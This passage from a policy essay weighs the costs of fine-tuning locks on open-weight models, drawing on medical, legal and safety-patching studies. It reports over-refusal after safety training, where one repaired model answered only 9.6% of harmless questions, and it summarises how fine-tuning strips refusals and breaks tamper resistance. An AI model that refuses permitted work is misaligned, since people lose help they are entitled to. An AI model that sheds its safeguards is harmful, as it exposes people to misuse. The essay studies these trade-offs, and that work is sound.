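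Local training should matter more in law than in medicine, because a model trained on the world's medical literature has already learned much of what a local doctor needs, while French case law is little help in a Bangladeshi dispute. The evidence roughly supports this.

### Records that can't leave the building

The clinic in the earlier examples runs its model on site because it doesn't want to send doctors' notes to an outside company. Hospitals in many countries don't permit the use of outside AI services with clinical data, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026). University Hospital Bonn therefore runs its own open-weight service for more than 10,000 employees. Where outside processing is possible, it depends on institutional review, contracts and legal compliance, as *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive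 Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) notes. In law, confidentiality and bar associations' ethics rules restrict the sharing of real case files, according to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026).

The institutions with the most useful data are often the least able to train models on someone else's servers, because training can expose so much confidential data. A doctor who asks an outside service one question sends one patient's details, but hosted fine-tuning would require the clinic to upload all 10,000 of its notes and letters. Removing names helps, though a rare disease and a date can still identify someone. A model trained on patient records may also reproduce fragments of them, so the clinic has to protect the model too.

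Privacy is mainly a reason to run a model locally, which a lock on fine-tuning still allows. It becomes an argument against locks when the local model must be retrained to do the job well.

### Advice for mothers in Kenya and Nigeria

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan organisation, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message. According to Canada's International Development Research Centre, which helped to fund the work, the service soon received more than 1,000 messages a day. In 2019 Jacaranda added a program that sorted messages by urgency and sent prewritten replies. In 2024 it completed UlizaLlama, a Swahili health model, which the news outlet Context says is built on Meta's Llama 3. Jacaranda designed the model so other organisations could run it on their own servers and adapt it to their own subjects.

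The research programme AI4D reports that Jacaranda's service has reached three million mothers in Kenya, and credits it with a 20% rise in attendance at prenatal checkups. But the service also relies on human staff and began years before UlizaLlama. *Jacaranda Health*, a profile by the Mulago Foundation, which funds the organisation, mentions a randomised trial of the service, not the model. No published trial appears to compare UlizaLlama with the unadapted Llama or a current general model.

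In a test on Swahili school subjects, Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* found that a strong general model could outrank a regionally adapted one.

Better evidence comes from HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs health chatbots on WhatsApp. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one on maternal health and one on vaccination. Two Nigerian physicians rated answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them, and flagged answers with serious problems.

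| | Maternal health, base model | Maternal health, fine-tuned | Vaccination, base model | Vaccination, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Advice unsuited to the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

Fine-tuning halved the number of serious problems in one subject and nearly tripled it in the other. One physician noted that the base model had recommended more ultrasound scans than a rural clinic could provide, the kind of mistake local training should correct. But the vaccination model became less suited to African settings after training on material chosen for Nigeria. About two thirds of its safety problems were about keeping vaccines cold.

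The most likely cause is the training data. A Nigerian doctor's pregnancy guides supplied about a third of the 36,000 maternal-health examples. The vaccination set had 9,000 examples and no such material, and GPT-4o wrote 89% of it from web pages. Because the sets differed in both size and quality, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Although the physicians were also co-authors and no patients took part, blinded ratings by local doctors are closer to clinical evidence than an exam score is.

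### Meditron and MedGemma

Meditron is a family of medical models from EPFL, a Swiss university. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, for which the team fine-tuned six general models on medical questions. The questions came from eight public datasets and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which based some of its questions on 46,469 clinical guidelines from 16 institutions around the world. Four physicians checked the instructions for generating questions and a small sample of the results.

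| Starting model | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion weights | 35.6 | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 31.9 | 42.7 | 10.7 |
| EuroLLM, 22 billion | 50.7 | 51.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 57.6 | 58.6 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 51.5 | 53.2 | 1.7 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 47.2 | 53.8 | 6.6 |

The scores are averages across four question-and-answer tests and HealthBench, on which an AI judge grades free-text answers against physicians' criteria. Gains were largest for the smallest models and tiny for Gemma, the strongest model. More than half of the small Apertus model's gain came from PubMedQA, a test with yes, no or maybe answers, where its score rose from 37.6% to 75.6%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the model may mostly have learned how to answer that type of question.

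Training on the guideline questions made little difference. The largest Apertus model's average score rose from 53.8 to 54.3 when the team left them out. The tests didn't focus on any one country's guidelines, though, so they could have missed a local benefit.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had an AI judge compare models' answers to expert-written clinical cases. For every fine-tuned model, the judge chose its answers over the base model's in 67% to 92% of comparisons. But the judge agreed with human raters less than the median human did, and it was worse than clinicians at telling safe answers from harmful ones. The team therefore warns against using it to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. None of these results comes from a clinical trial.

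MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, averaged 60.7 on the same five tests, ahead of both plain Gemma and the Meditron version. But the AI judge preferred the Meditron version to MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons, so a model with lower exam scores can still be judged better on free-text answers.

Specialisation can also damage a related skill. In Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the 27-billion-weight MedGemma scored 69 on a test of reading laboratory reports, while the Gemma model of the same size scored 89. On a medical entrance exam, MedGemma scored 70.2% and Gemini 3 Pro, a general closed model, scored 86.1%.

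Other teams have fine-tuned MedGemma for local needs. *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs* (2025) prepares it to work with Malaysia's treatment guidelines, and *From Manuals to Maintenance* (2026) turns it into an assistant for people who repair scanners in poorer countries. Both teams evaluated their results using only automated metrics, and the scanner team says expert testing is required before real use.

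### When medical training adds nothing

When developers announce a medical model, they often compare it with a model of a different size or give both models a prompt that happens to suit the new one. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and Lipton, 2024) avoided both problems by comparing each of seven medical language models with the model it was adapted from and choosing the best prompt for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2% and about the same in the rest.

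A larger study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), tested ten medical models and added questions about real clinical notes. On the clinical-note questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their base models and lost 56.7%. After the team fine-tuned each medical model and its base on the training examples for each test, the medical models kept an average lead of 1.6% on knowledge questions and had no lead on clinical notes.

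Most of these medical models were further pretrained on public material such as journal articles, much of which general models had probably already trained on. Journal articles are also poor preparation for clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and grammatical errors. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer base models are stronger, so they may be harder to improve this way. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that further training of well-trained models struggled to add medical skill without reducing general skill.

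The clinic's project is different because no developer has trained on its notes or letters. Results are better for narrow tasks like this. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model fine-tuned to extract facts from radiology reports matched a leading hosted model, and the training ran on a consumer graphics card. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights detected surgical complications as well as experts. However, *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) warns that a model trained on very few labelled examples tends to memorise them instead of learning the task.

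### Sorting court opinions

Legal researchers study courts by recording facts about thousands of opinions, such as which side won or whether the judges overruled a precedent. Research assistants can label only dozens of examples an hour. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) turned two databases of decisions by the US Supreme Court and federal appeals courts into 260 classification tasks. They trained models on some of the 24,916 cases and tested them on others.

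Always choosing the most common answer would score 40%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% without training and 87% after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best closed model in the test, scored 78%, and a fine-tuned model with only 135 million weights scored 77%. The team also trained Llama on ten of the tasks separately. On seven of them, it matched or beat Claude after training on hundreds of examples, which is often few enough for a legal scholar to label.

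Broad legal training helped much less. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text in general, scored 47%, four points above its base model but below the Llama model without fine-tuning. Even training on closely related tasks was a poor substitute for training on the target tasks. A model trained only on appeals-court tasks scored 51.6% on Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82.4% for the one trained on both.

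It is unclear how much of Lawma's lead remains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared Lawma with GPT-4 in the first version of their study, published in July 2024. Lawma still led in the April 2025 revision, which added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, but those models are now old too. Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on the 260 tasks, and those models may well have closed the nine-point gap.

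More recent work suggests that such tasks are still hard for smaller general models. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tested how well models could classify the way later cases had treated a precedent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with broad labels, at 79%, and GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with finer ones, at 68%. *LAMUS* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights reached 85.3% at classifying sentences by their role in a US legal argument, well above what prompting achieved.

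### Models for one country's law

The strongest recent result outside the United States comes from China. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on 2.73 million examples from court documents. Each example contained a question, the court's answer, and a chain of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Because the reasoning was much longer than the answer, ordinary training would have concentrated on the reasoning. The team therefore averaged the error over each part separately and minimised

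λ · (average error on the reasoning) + (1 − λ) · (average error on the answer)

where λ sets the balance. They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to answer questions and training rewards its better attempts.

The test, *ChJGBench* (2026), uses 3,462 real cases. Hu also led the team that built it. Qwen's average score rose from 64.1 to 77.9 out of 100, while the best general model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 74.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 74.0, so Qwen needed the training recipe to beat Gemini.

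The largest gain was in finding the statutes that apply to a case, where the score rose from 31.5 to 68.9. Gemini remained better at predicting fines and prison terms. The team also trained the model on US cases, and its score on judicial ethics questions rose from 59.6% to 68.8%, still far below GPT-5.1's 83.6%.

Other Chinese results are similar. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 68 for a specialised model and 61 for the best general ones, some of which were already old. The specialised model gained most on knowledge and classification, but did worse than leading general models at identifying the parties' claims and the points in dispute. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) reports the same weakness in an early legal model, which beat a general model of the same size on tasks that required legal knowledge but lost on those that required deduction.

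Some countries have far less digital legal material to train on. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, wrote 2,165 questions and answers in Bangla and English from six Bangladeshi acts and used them to train small Qwen models to answer from legal provisions supplied in the prompt. On one English test, the smallest model improved from 2 to 34 out of 100. The largest, with 4 billion weights, showed no detectable overall gain, because it improved in Bangla but got worse on several English tests. At every size, training largely stopped the models from drifting into English when they should have answered in Bangla, which happened in about half of those answers before training and fewer than 1% afterwards.

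*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the Czech Republic's top courts follow the letter of the law too rigidly, for instance by rejecting an appeal that was filed a day late because the lawyer was in hospital. Lawyers first had to label 9,183 paragraphs from 272 decisions, and the team continued pretraining its models on 300,511 more. The best system separated formalistic decisions from others with a score of 83.8%, and the results cast doubt on the courts' reputation for formalism.

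In both fields, successful projects mostly gave a model information it lacked, such as a country's statutes or a researcher's own categories, with enough reliable examples to learn from. Failed projects often repeated public text or used poor examples. Broad reasoning seems to depend more on the starting model than on adaptation.

### Accuracy, or privacy and control?

*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) tested whether a model small enough to run locally could diagnose patients from written cases. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-35B was right 87.9% of the time. The table shows this result alongside the legal ones.

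| Task | Adapted open model | Leading general model in the same study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying US court opinions | 87 | 78 | +9 |
| Chinese labour law | 68 | 61 | +7 |
| Chinese court cases | 77.9 | 74.7 | +3.2 |
| Diagnosis | 87.9 | 89.4 | −1.5 |

Developers have since released stronger general models than any in the third column, so the adapted models' lead in accuracy may now be small or gone. But for a hospital or law firm that can't use an outside service, the relevant comparison is with the best unadapted model it can run. In law, training added 28 points to Llama on US opinions and 14 to Qwen on Chinese cases. In diagnosis, Gemma 4 31B scored 86.5% without fine-tuning, and the adapted Qwen model's 1.4-point lead over it is well within the margin of error.

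For diagnosis, then, nearly all the benefit of a local model is privacy, cost and control, which a hospital gets from holding the weights, even if it trains nothing. The radiology study lists the advantages as keeping patient data in the institution, paying no fee per query, and having a fixed version that no supplier can change or withdraw.

Fine-tuning also saves money on hardware. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, fine-tuned legal models with 7 to 14 billion weights can match general ones four to five times their size. A small firm or a dental school may be able to afford hardware for the smaller model but not the larger one. Without fine-tuning, such an institution would have to accept worse results or send its records elsewhere.

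### What a lock would change

The narrow tasks that gain the most from training also need the least training. Lawma's training examples average about 3,900 tokens. By the six-operations rule, training an 8-billion-weight model on 500 of them for 20 passes takes less than an hour and a half of processor time. DLR-Lock slowed a simple classification task by a factor of 14.7 in ordinary code. The same slowdown here would raise the time to about 19 hours and the cost from $4 to $57, at $3 an hour. A legal scholar could accept that, but the cost of training on all 260 tasks would rise from about $590 to $8,600, which is harder to fit into a university budget. SpecDef would make training fail in both cases.

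A lock could also hurt hospitals that never train a model. The 8-billion-weight Qwen model lost 15 points on a general knowledge exam when Apple's team locked it. No medical fine-tune in the Meditron study gained that much on the study's tests. If developers couldn't avoid this loss, a hospital that had to keep its records in-house would have a worse model.

Old unlocked models would remain available, and for years they may be good enough for sorting documents. They are weaker substitutes for newer models in legal reasoning. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model that compared well with GPT-3.5, but the legal model scored only 37.3 in Hu and colleagues' test, where Qwen3-8B scored 64.1 with no legal training.

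The same test gives a rough idea of how much performance users would lose if new models were locked. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, which scored 64.5. If Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, had been impossible to adapt, a legal team could have trained the older Llama or used Qwen unadapted. Either option would have scored 13 to 14 points below the adapted Qwen. Some of the difference between the two models reflects Qwen's better Chinese rather than its age, so the loss might be smaller in other languages.

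## Would locks stop people from making models safer?

General locks would stop some people from making models safer, because they obstruct training that repairs a model as much as training that damages it. Outside teams have retrained open-weight models to give far fewer harmful answers and have taught safety filters to recognise local slang. But ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a lock would prevent some harm as well as some repairs. A few kinds of repair would still be possible because they don't involve training the locked model.

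### Patching a model

People other than the developer can find a safety fault in a model and fix it themselves. Suppose the clinic's model answers questions about overdoses carefully in English but recklessly in the language most patients speak. The clinic can collect such questions, write better answers and fine-tune the model on them. It doesn't have to wait for a developer who may not know about the fault or speak the language.

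In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose fixing models with small updates, like those software companies issue between major versions. AI developers often release major versions only once or twice a year, which leaves known faults in place for months. The proposed patch is a learned prefix, 50 rows of numbers that the software places in front of every prompt, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts the prefix until the model's answers resemble those of a safer model. In tests, the patch reduced toxic text and gender bias almost to the safer model's level, while instructing the model to be safe or unbiased achieved little.

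A software patch usually changes a few identifiable lines of code, but a model's faults are harder to isolate because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that some of the components involved in refusing harmful requests are also involved in making up facts, so training that reduced invented facts also weakened refusals. Anyone who patches a model has to test behaviour the patch was not meant to change.

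### Two repairs of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and reports much better results with a separate risk-control system. To make it safer, people who run the model themselves have to provide such a system or change the model.

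According to the model card for *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft made the model by retraining DeepSeek-R1 on 110,000 public safety examples and about 350,000 of its own, which were in several languages and covered topics where people had reported bias. Microsoft compared the result with the original and with *R1 1776*, a version that the AI search company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese political censorship. The harmful requests in the comparison came from HarmBench, a public test.

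| Microsoft's measurements | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Previously blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers, out of 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| General knowledge exam | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

Microsoft's patch more than halved the harmful answers without lowering general ability. More than half of that improvement came from requests for copyrighted text. The share of chemical and biological requests the model fulfilled fell from 35.7% to 14.3%, but the share of cybercrime requests fell only from 51.9% to 38.5%. Patches can also have side effects. Perplexity's version scored more than eight points lower than the original in Chinese mathematics and fulfilled slightly more harmful requests. Microsoft ran these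 tests on its own product and a competitor's, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) improved the safety of smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They gave R1 harmful requests, told it to refuse when it noticed a clear risk, and kept 15,000 examples in which it refused. Fine-tuning on these examples reduced the 32-billion-weight model's score on one test of harmful compliance from 0.25 to 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. When harmful requests were disguised using one method, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The model's average score on mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness tests rose from 69.7 to 70.3.

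The repaired models also refused many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested them with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, and described the increase in refusals as slight. The largest model fully answered 94.0% of the questions before the repair and 79.2% after, while the 7-billion-weight model fell from 90.0% to 9.6%. That model would be nearly useless to a clinic that asks about poisons and overdoses every day. The clinic could add harmless questions with full answers to the training data and retrain the model, but only if the model could still be trained.

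If each of the 15,000 examples has 1,000 tokens, training the largest model takes about two hours of processor time by the six-operations rule and costs $6. DLR-Lock's factor of 16.5 for everyday instructions would raise that to 33 hours and about $100, which most laboratories could pay. SpecDef would make ordinary training fail, so there would be no patch. Adding refusals and removing them both take short training runs, and a general lock strong enough to prevent one will usually prevent the other.

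### Filters that understand local slang

Safety training works less well in languages with little text to train on. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in these languages as in languages with plenty of text, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards. One remedy is a safety classifier, a separate model that flags harmful prompts and answers. Most classifiers are trained mainly on English, so they need training in these languages too.

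In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier with 8 billion weights, to the way people write in Taiwan. They trained an adapter on one processor with 16,267 prompts, most of them from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular discussion board. On a test of 665 prompts, the original missed 58 of the 133 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the rest. The adapted version missed 8 and wrongly flagged one. About 69% of the original's misses were insults or other harmful content phrased as casual questions, which is common in Taiwanese internet slang. The adapted version also did better on a general moderation test. The Taiwanese test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so the classifier may do worse on prompts from other sources.

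Other projects have adapted or built filters for their own regions. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes an adapter for ten Indian languages, with an average gain of about 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an Arabic and English filter that also checks whether answers fit regional norms.

Singapore's LionGuard shows that building a local filter doesn't always require fine-tuning a large model. The government's technology agency built it to catch abuse in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The first version, described in *LionGuard* (2024), caught an insult that three general filters missed. The insult was built on "CECA", a trade agreement with India whose name some Singaporeans use as a slur. But LionGuard missed a post calling immigrants leeches, which two of those filters caught.

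For the second version, *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used an unmodified OpenAI model to turn each text into a row of numbers and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. On a Singlish test, it scored 88.1 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, compared with 69.6 for the best general filter. In an earlier trial, Tan and colleagues compared this design with a fine-tuned Llama Guard. The two scored about the same on the team's own test, but Llama Guard scored four points higher on the Singlish test. Fine-tuning Llama Guard took 16 hours on a data-centre processor, while training the small classifier took a minute on an ordinary one.

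Neither DLR-Lock nor SpecDef would obstruct the LionGuard design, because training the classifier doesn't send corrections back through the large model. The design depends on the quality of the numbers that the large model produces. With open-weight alternatives to OpenAI's model, the Singlish score fell to between 45 and 61. The team also has to retest and perhaps retrain its classifier whenever OpenAI changes the model.

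A separate filter also lets a user make a locked model safer without changing it. The clinic could train an unlocked classifier on local speech and use it to filter a locked chat model. Classifiers only label text, so developers have little safety reason to lock them. But a filter can only block a bad answer, not replace it with the good one the clinic may need.

### Is removing censorship a patch?

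Perplexity would call R1 1776, its modified version of R1, a patch. The company said it couldn't use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. Microsoft says its own aim is to reduce "CCP-aligned restrictions", meaning those that follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. It also warns that its model's political answers could conflict with local laws or platform policies.

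Chinese officials would probably see the same change as removing a safeguard. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), President Xi Jinping encouraged open AI in July 2026 but also called on developers to "ensure security and controllability". A government that counts political stability as part of security could say the uncensored model is less safe.

Chu and colleagues found the same disagreement in their tests. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The Taiwanese annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion.

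Some faults are less contested. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two companies that tested Qwen models in October and released modified versions. Interpretic AI measured and removed political censorship. Hirundo found that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the instructions, a fault hardly anybody would defend. As of November 1, no third party had replicated either result, and both companies have an interest in showing that the original models need fixing.

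A lock would keep a developer's political restrictions in place along with the model's security faults. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so users elsewhere would have to live with both. A lock would also stop a government from retraining a foreign model to avoid topics the government dislikes, so some opponents of censorship might favour locks on models without political restrictions.

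### Learning from harmful material

A moderation model has to learn from the content it is meant to catch. Chu and colleagues trained and tested theirs with 1,302 harmful prompts. Few of these came from real chatbot conversations, so the team generated more with a model whose refusals someone had removed, and people checked the results. A strong lock on every model would have made a model without refusals harder to obtain, even though the team used it to build a safety filter.

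A targeted lock could interfere with this work if harmful text triggered it regardless of what the model was learning to do with that text. It could then hinder training a classifier to label threats as unsafe, as well as training a chatbot to write them. Existing trainability tests mostly use harmless subjects, so they don't show whether locks have this problem.

The problem is harder in cyber defence, because finding a weakness to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem for data filtering. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* notes that some specialised cyber models have reduced guardrails, which increases the risk of misuse. Microsoft trained its own model to forget harmful material unrelated to cyber defence, such as help with weapons, and monitors how customers use the model.

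A company of Microsoft's size can build such a model without anyone's permission, but a hospital's security team or a small security firm is more likely to fine-tune an open-weight one. If developers locked the best models against cybersecurity fine-tuning, these defenders would need to get vetted access or buy a large company's product. Attackers would face the same lock, so the effect on security depends on which side relies more on fine-tuning. No published study appears to measure this.

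### Training models in order to study them

Safety researchers often train a model to behave badly on purpose, to see how the behaviour arises and what stops it. *The Missing Half* (2026) studied risky behaviour that appears while a model is training. The researchers fine-tuned some models on harmful answers and others on refusals, including refusals of 100 harmful questions. Teaching Llama 3.1 8B to refuse barely reduced its risk score, while harmful training unexpectedly lowered it. They concluded that ordinary refusal training doesn't reliably fix this kind of risk, which they couldn't have learned by only prompting the models.

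Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Their survey sets out what researchers still need:

- common tests of how dangerous a model becomes when someone deliberately modifies it
- cheaper ways to evaluate the thousands of derivatives already in circulation
- openness about safety methods and evaluations, as well as weights
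- legal "safe harbours", or promises not to pursue people who test models in good faith, which some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer

The first of these requires training. Of the models reviewed, only gpt-oss came with published pre-release tests of this kind, so outsiders have to test the rest. A lock would make that testing more expensive, including tests of the lock itself. A researcher who doubts a claimed locking factor of 100 may have to spend up to 100 times the usual amount to check it. Casper and colleagues note that independent teams have usually broken tamper-resistant models within several hundred training steps, even when the original papers reported resistance to thousands of examples or more.

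The survey's researchers still want better tamper resistance, as long as it does little damage to harmless abilities. Much research can also continue on older models or by reading a locked model's internal activity. But results from older models may not hold for the newest ones, whose risks matter most.

### Ordinary training can make models less safe

Harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusals because later training changes them more easily than it changes knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes evidence for this from selected models. This difference would also explain why 15,000 examples are enough to add refusals.

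In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) measured the damage in three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights. The study appeared in August 2026, with a correction in September. Paramkusham trained adapters for healthcare, law and finance on public sets of exam questions, contracts, financial questions and similar material, then gave each model 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share each model didn't refuse, averaged over three runs.

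| Model | Before training | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion weights | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing even before fine-tuning. For the other two models, the share rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, including runs on deliberately misleading data. The first version of the study reported that Llama's share rose from 13% to 70% after legal training, but most of that rise came from scoring software that failed to recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes.

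The clinic would care more about accuracy than about refusing to help criminals. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma's score fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after healthcare training, and Llama's fell from 43.4% to 40.8%. After legal and financial training, Llama's score rose by about two points.

Paramkusham also tried three ways of protecting the models' safety during or after fine-tuning, and none made the two safety-trained models refuse more harmful requests overall. One mixed supposedly safe conversations into the training data. In Gemma's healthcare version, this did more damage than the fine-tuning it was meant to correct, raising the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 11.8% to 56.5%. Most of the added conversations were helpful answers, not refusals, so they may have taught the model to comply.

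These results come from very small models, and the scoring was based only on refusal phrases, so some of the answers counted as non-refusals may have been useless rather than harmful. The results still support the case for locks. Far more people fine-tune models for ordinary work than to improve safety, and many probably never test for lost refusals. A small loss of safety in each of thousands of fine-tuned models could outweigh the benefit of a few careful patches.

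However, a lock prevents this damage only if it discourages people from fine-tuning. Those who pay for the extra processor time may still weaken the model's refusals, and may have less money left to test and repair it. Developers could reduce accidental damage more directly by publishing refusal examples and a simple safety test with each model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes patching fine-tuned models without further training, although such patches can also cause needless refusals.

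### When the developer stops patching

People who download an unlocked model can repair their own copies. With a locked model, they depend on the developer to publish a new version and have to install it themselves.

A developer that is still active could fix faults reasonably well by keeping an unlocked copy of the model, training a patch on it and publishing the result. A learned prefix like Arif and colleagues' would suit this because it is tiny and users can add it without training anything. The prefix should work on a SpecDef model, whose answers match those of the unlocked copy, but would need testing on a DLR-Lock model, whose answers differ slightly. Users would still depend on the developer to decide which faults to fix, and it may never prioritize a fault in Acholi or Singlish.

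If the developer closes, loses interest or moves on to a newer model, the faults in the old locked model remain. Users could still add instructions and filters, or switch to another model. But a hospital that has tested one version for a particular job may be slow to switch, and the newer model may not fit on its computers. The developer could promise to publish the unlocked weights when support ends, but that would also give attackers an unlocked model.

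Third parties also stop maintaining their patches. Microsoft reports that it stopped collecting data for MAI-DS-R1 in March 2025 and does not update the model with new data. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no company has served the model on OpenRouter since December 12, 2025. But both the original and patched weights remain available, so anyone with enough computing power can continue the work. If DeepSeek had locked R1 with something as strong as SpecDef, Microsoft might have been unable to patch it, and nobody else could easily take over if DeepSeek stopped maintaining it.

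## How much would be lost in all?

No published study appears to measure the total loss. People have shared hundreds of thousands of adapted models, but many are little used, and some users could manage without fine-tuning. In a simple worked example, a lock that makes training 6.4 times as expensive removes about a fifth of the net value of adaptation if every user can pay the higher price, and more than two fifths if three users in ten can't. Good unlocked alternatives reduce the loss, so its size depends heavily on whether one developer locks its models or every developer does.

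### How many models people adapt

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Paid annotators also traced the origins of 2,875 of the most popular models. Within that group, 21% of downloads were of models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with correct answers) and 16% were of models made by continued pretraining.

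The group accounts for about half of all downloads. Even if nobody had adapted any of the other models, models made with these two kinds of training would account for about 18% of all downloads, and the true share is probably higher. Adapters and other methods that need little compute are also spreading. Models made with them accounted for 0.7% of the group's downloads up to 2022 and 8.8% in 2025.

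Some derivatives involve no training. Many people store a published model's weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. Three groups that mainly repackage models this way accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A lock on training would not directly stop this repackaging.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on the same site and found about 191,000 links between a model and a version fine-tuned from it. The map relies on uploaders to name a model's parent, so it misses any model whose uploader didn't.

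One of the trees starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Developers made 18 models directly from Granite, 5 by fine-tuning it and 13 by compressing it. The 128 models in later generations all descend from two of the fine-tuned ones. A lock that stopped those two projects would have removed the starting point for all 128, although some of their makers might have started from another model.

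Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and most often they list English. Among models that list any language, more than three quarters include English, while 4.4% include Chinese, the next most common. This suggests that projects like the Ugandan and Basque ones are a small part of the total, even though some of them gained a great deal from training. It doesn't prove that the derivatives lost their other languages, since someone who trains a multilingual model on English examples may list only English.

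Hugging Face (2026) updated some of these figures in March. The site grew to 13 million users in 2025 and holds more than two million public models. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 113,000 derivatives, and Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. Locking Alibaba's future models could disrupt much of this work, though the existing Qwen models would stay unlocked.

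### Why counts are a poor measure of benefit

Many uploaded models may have benefited hardly anyone. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and interest in a model lasts about six weeks on average. Laufer and colleagues found a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the descriptions of about 30% of derivatives, which suggests their makers did not expect many users. Some are probably exercises or failed experiments.

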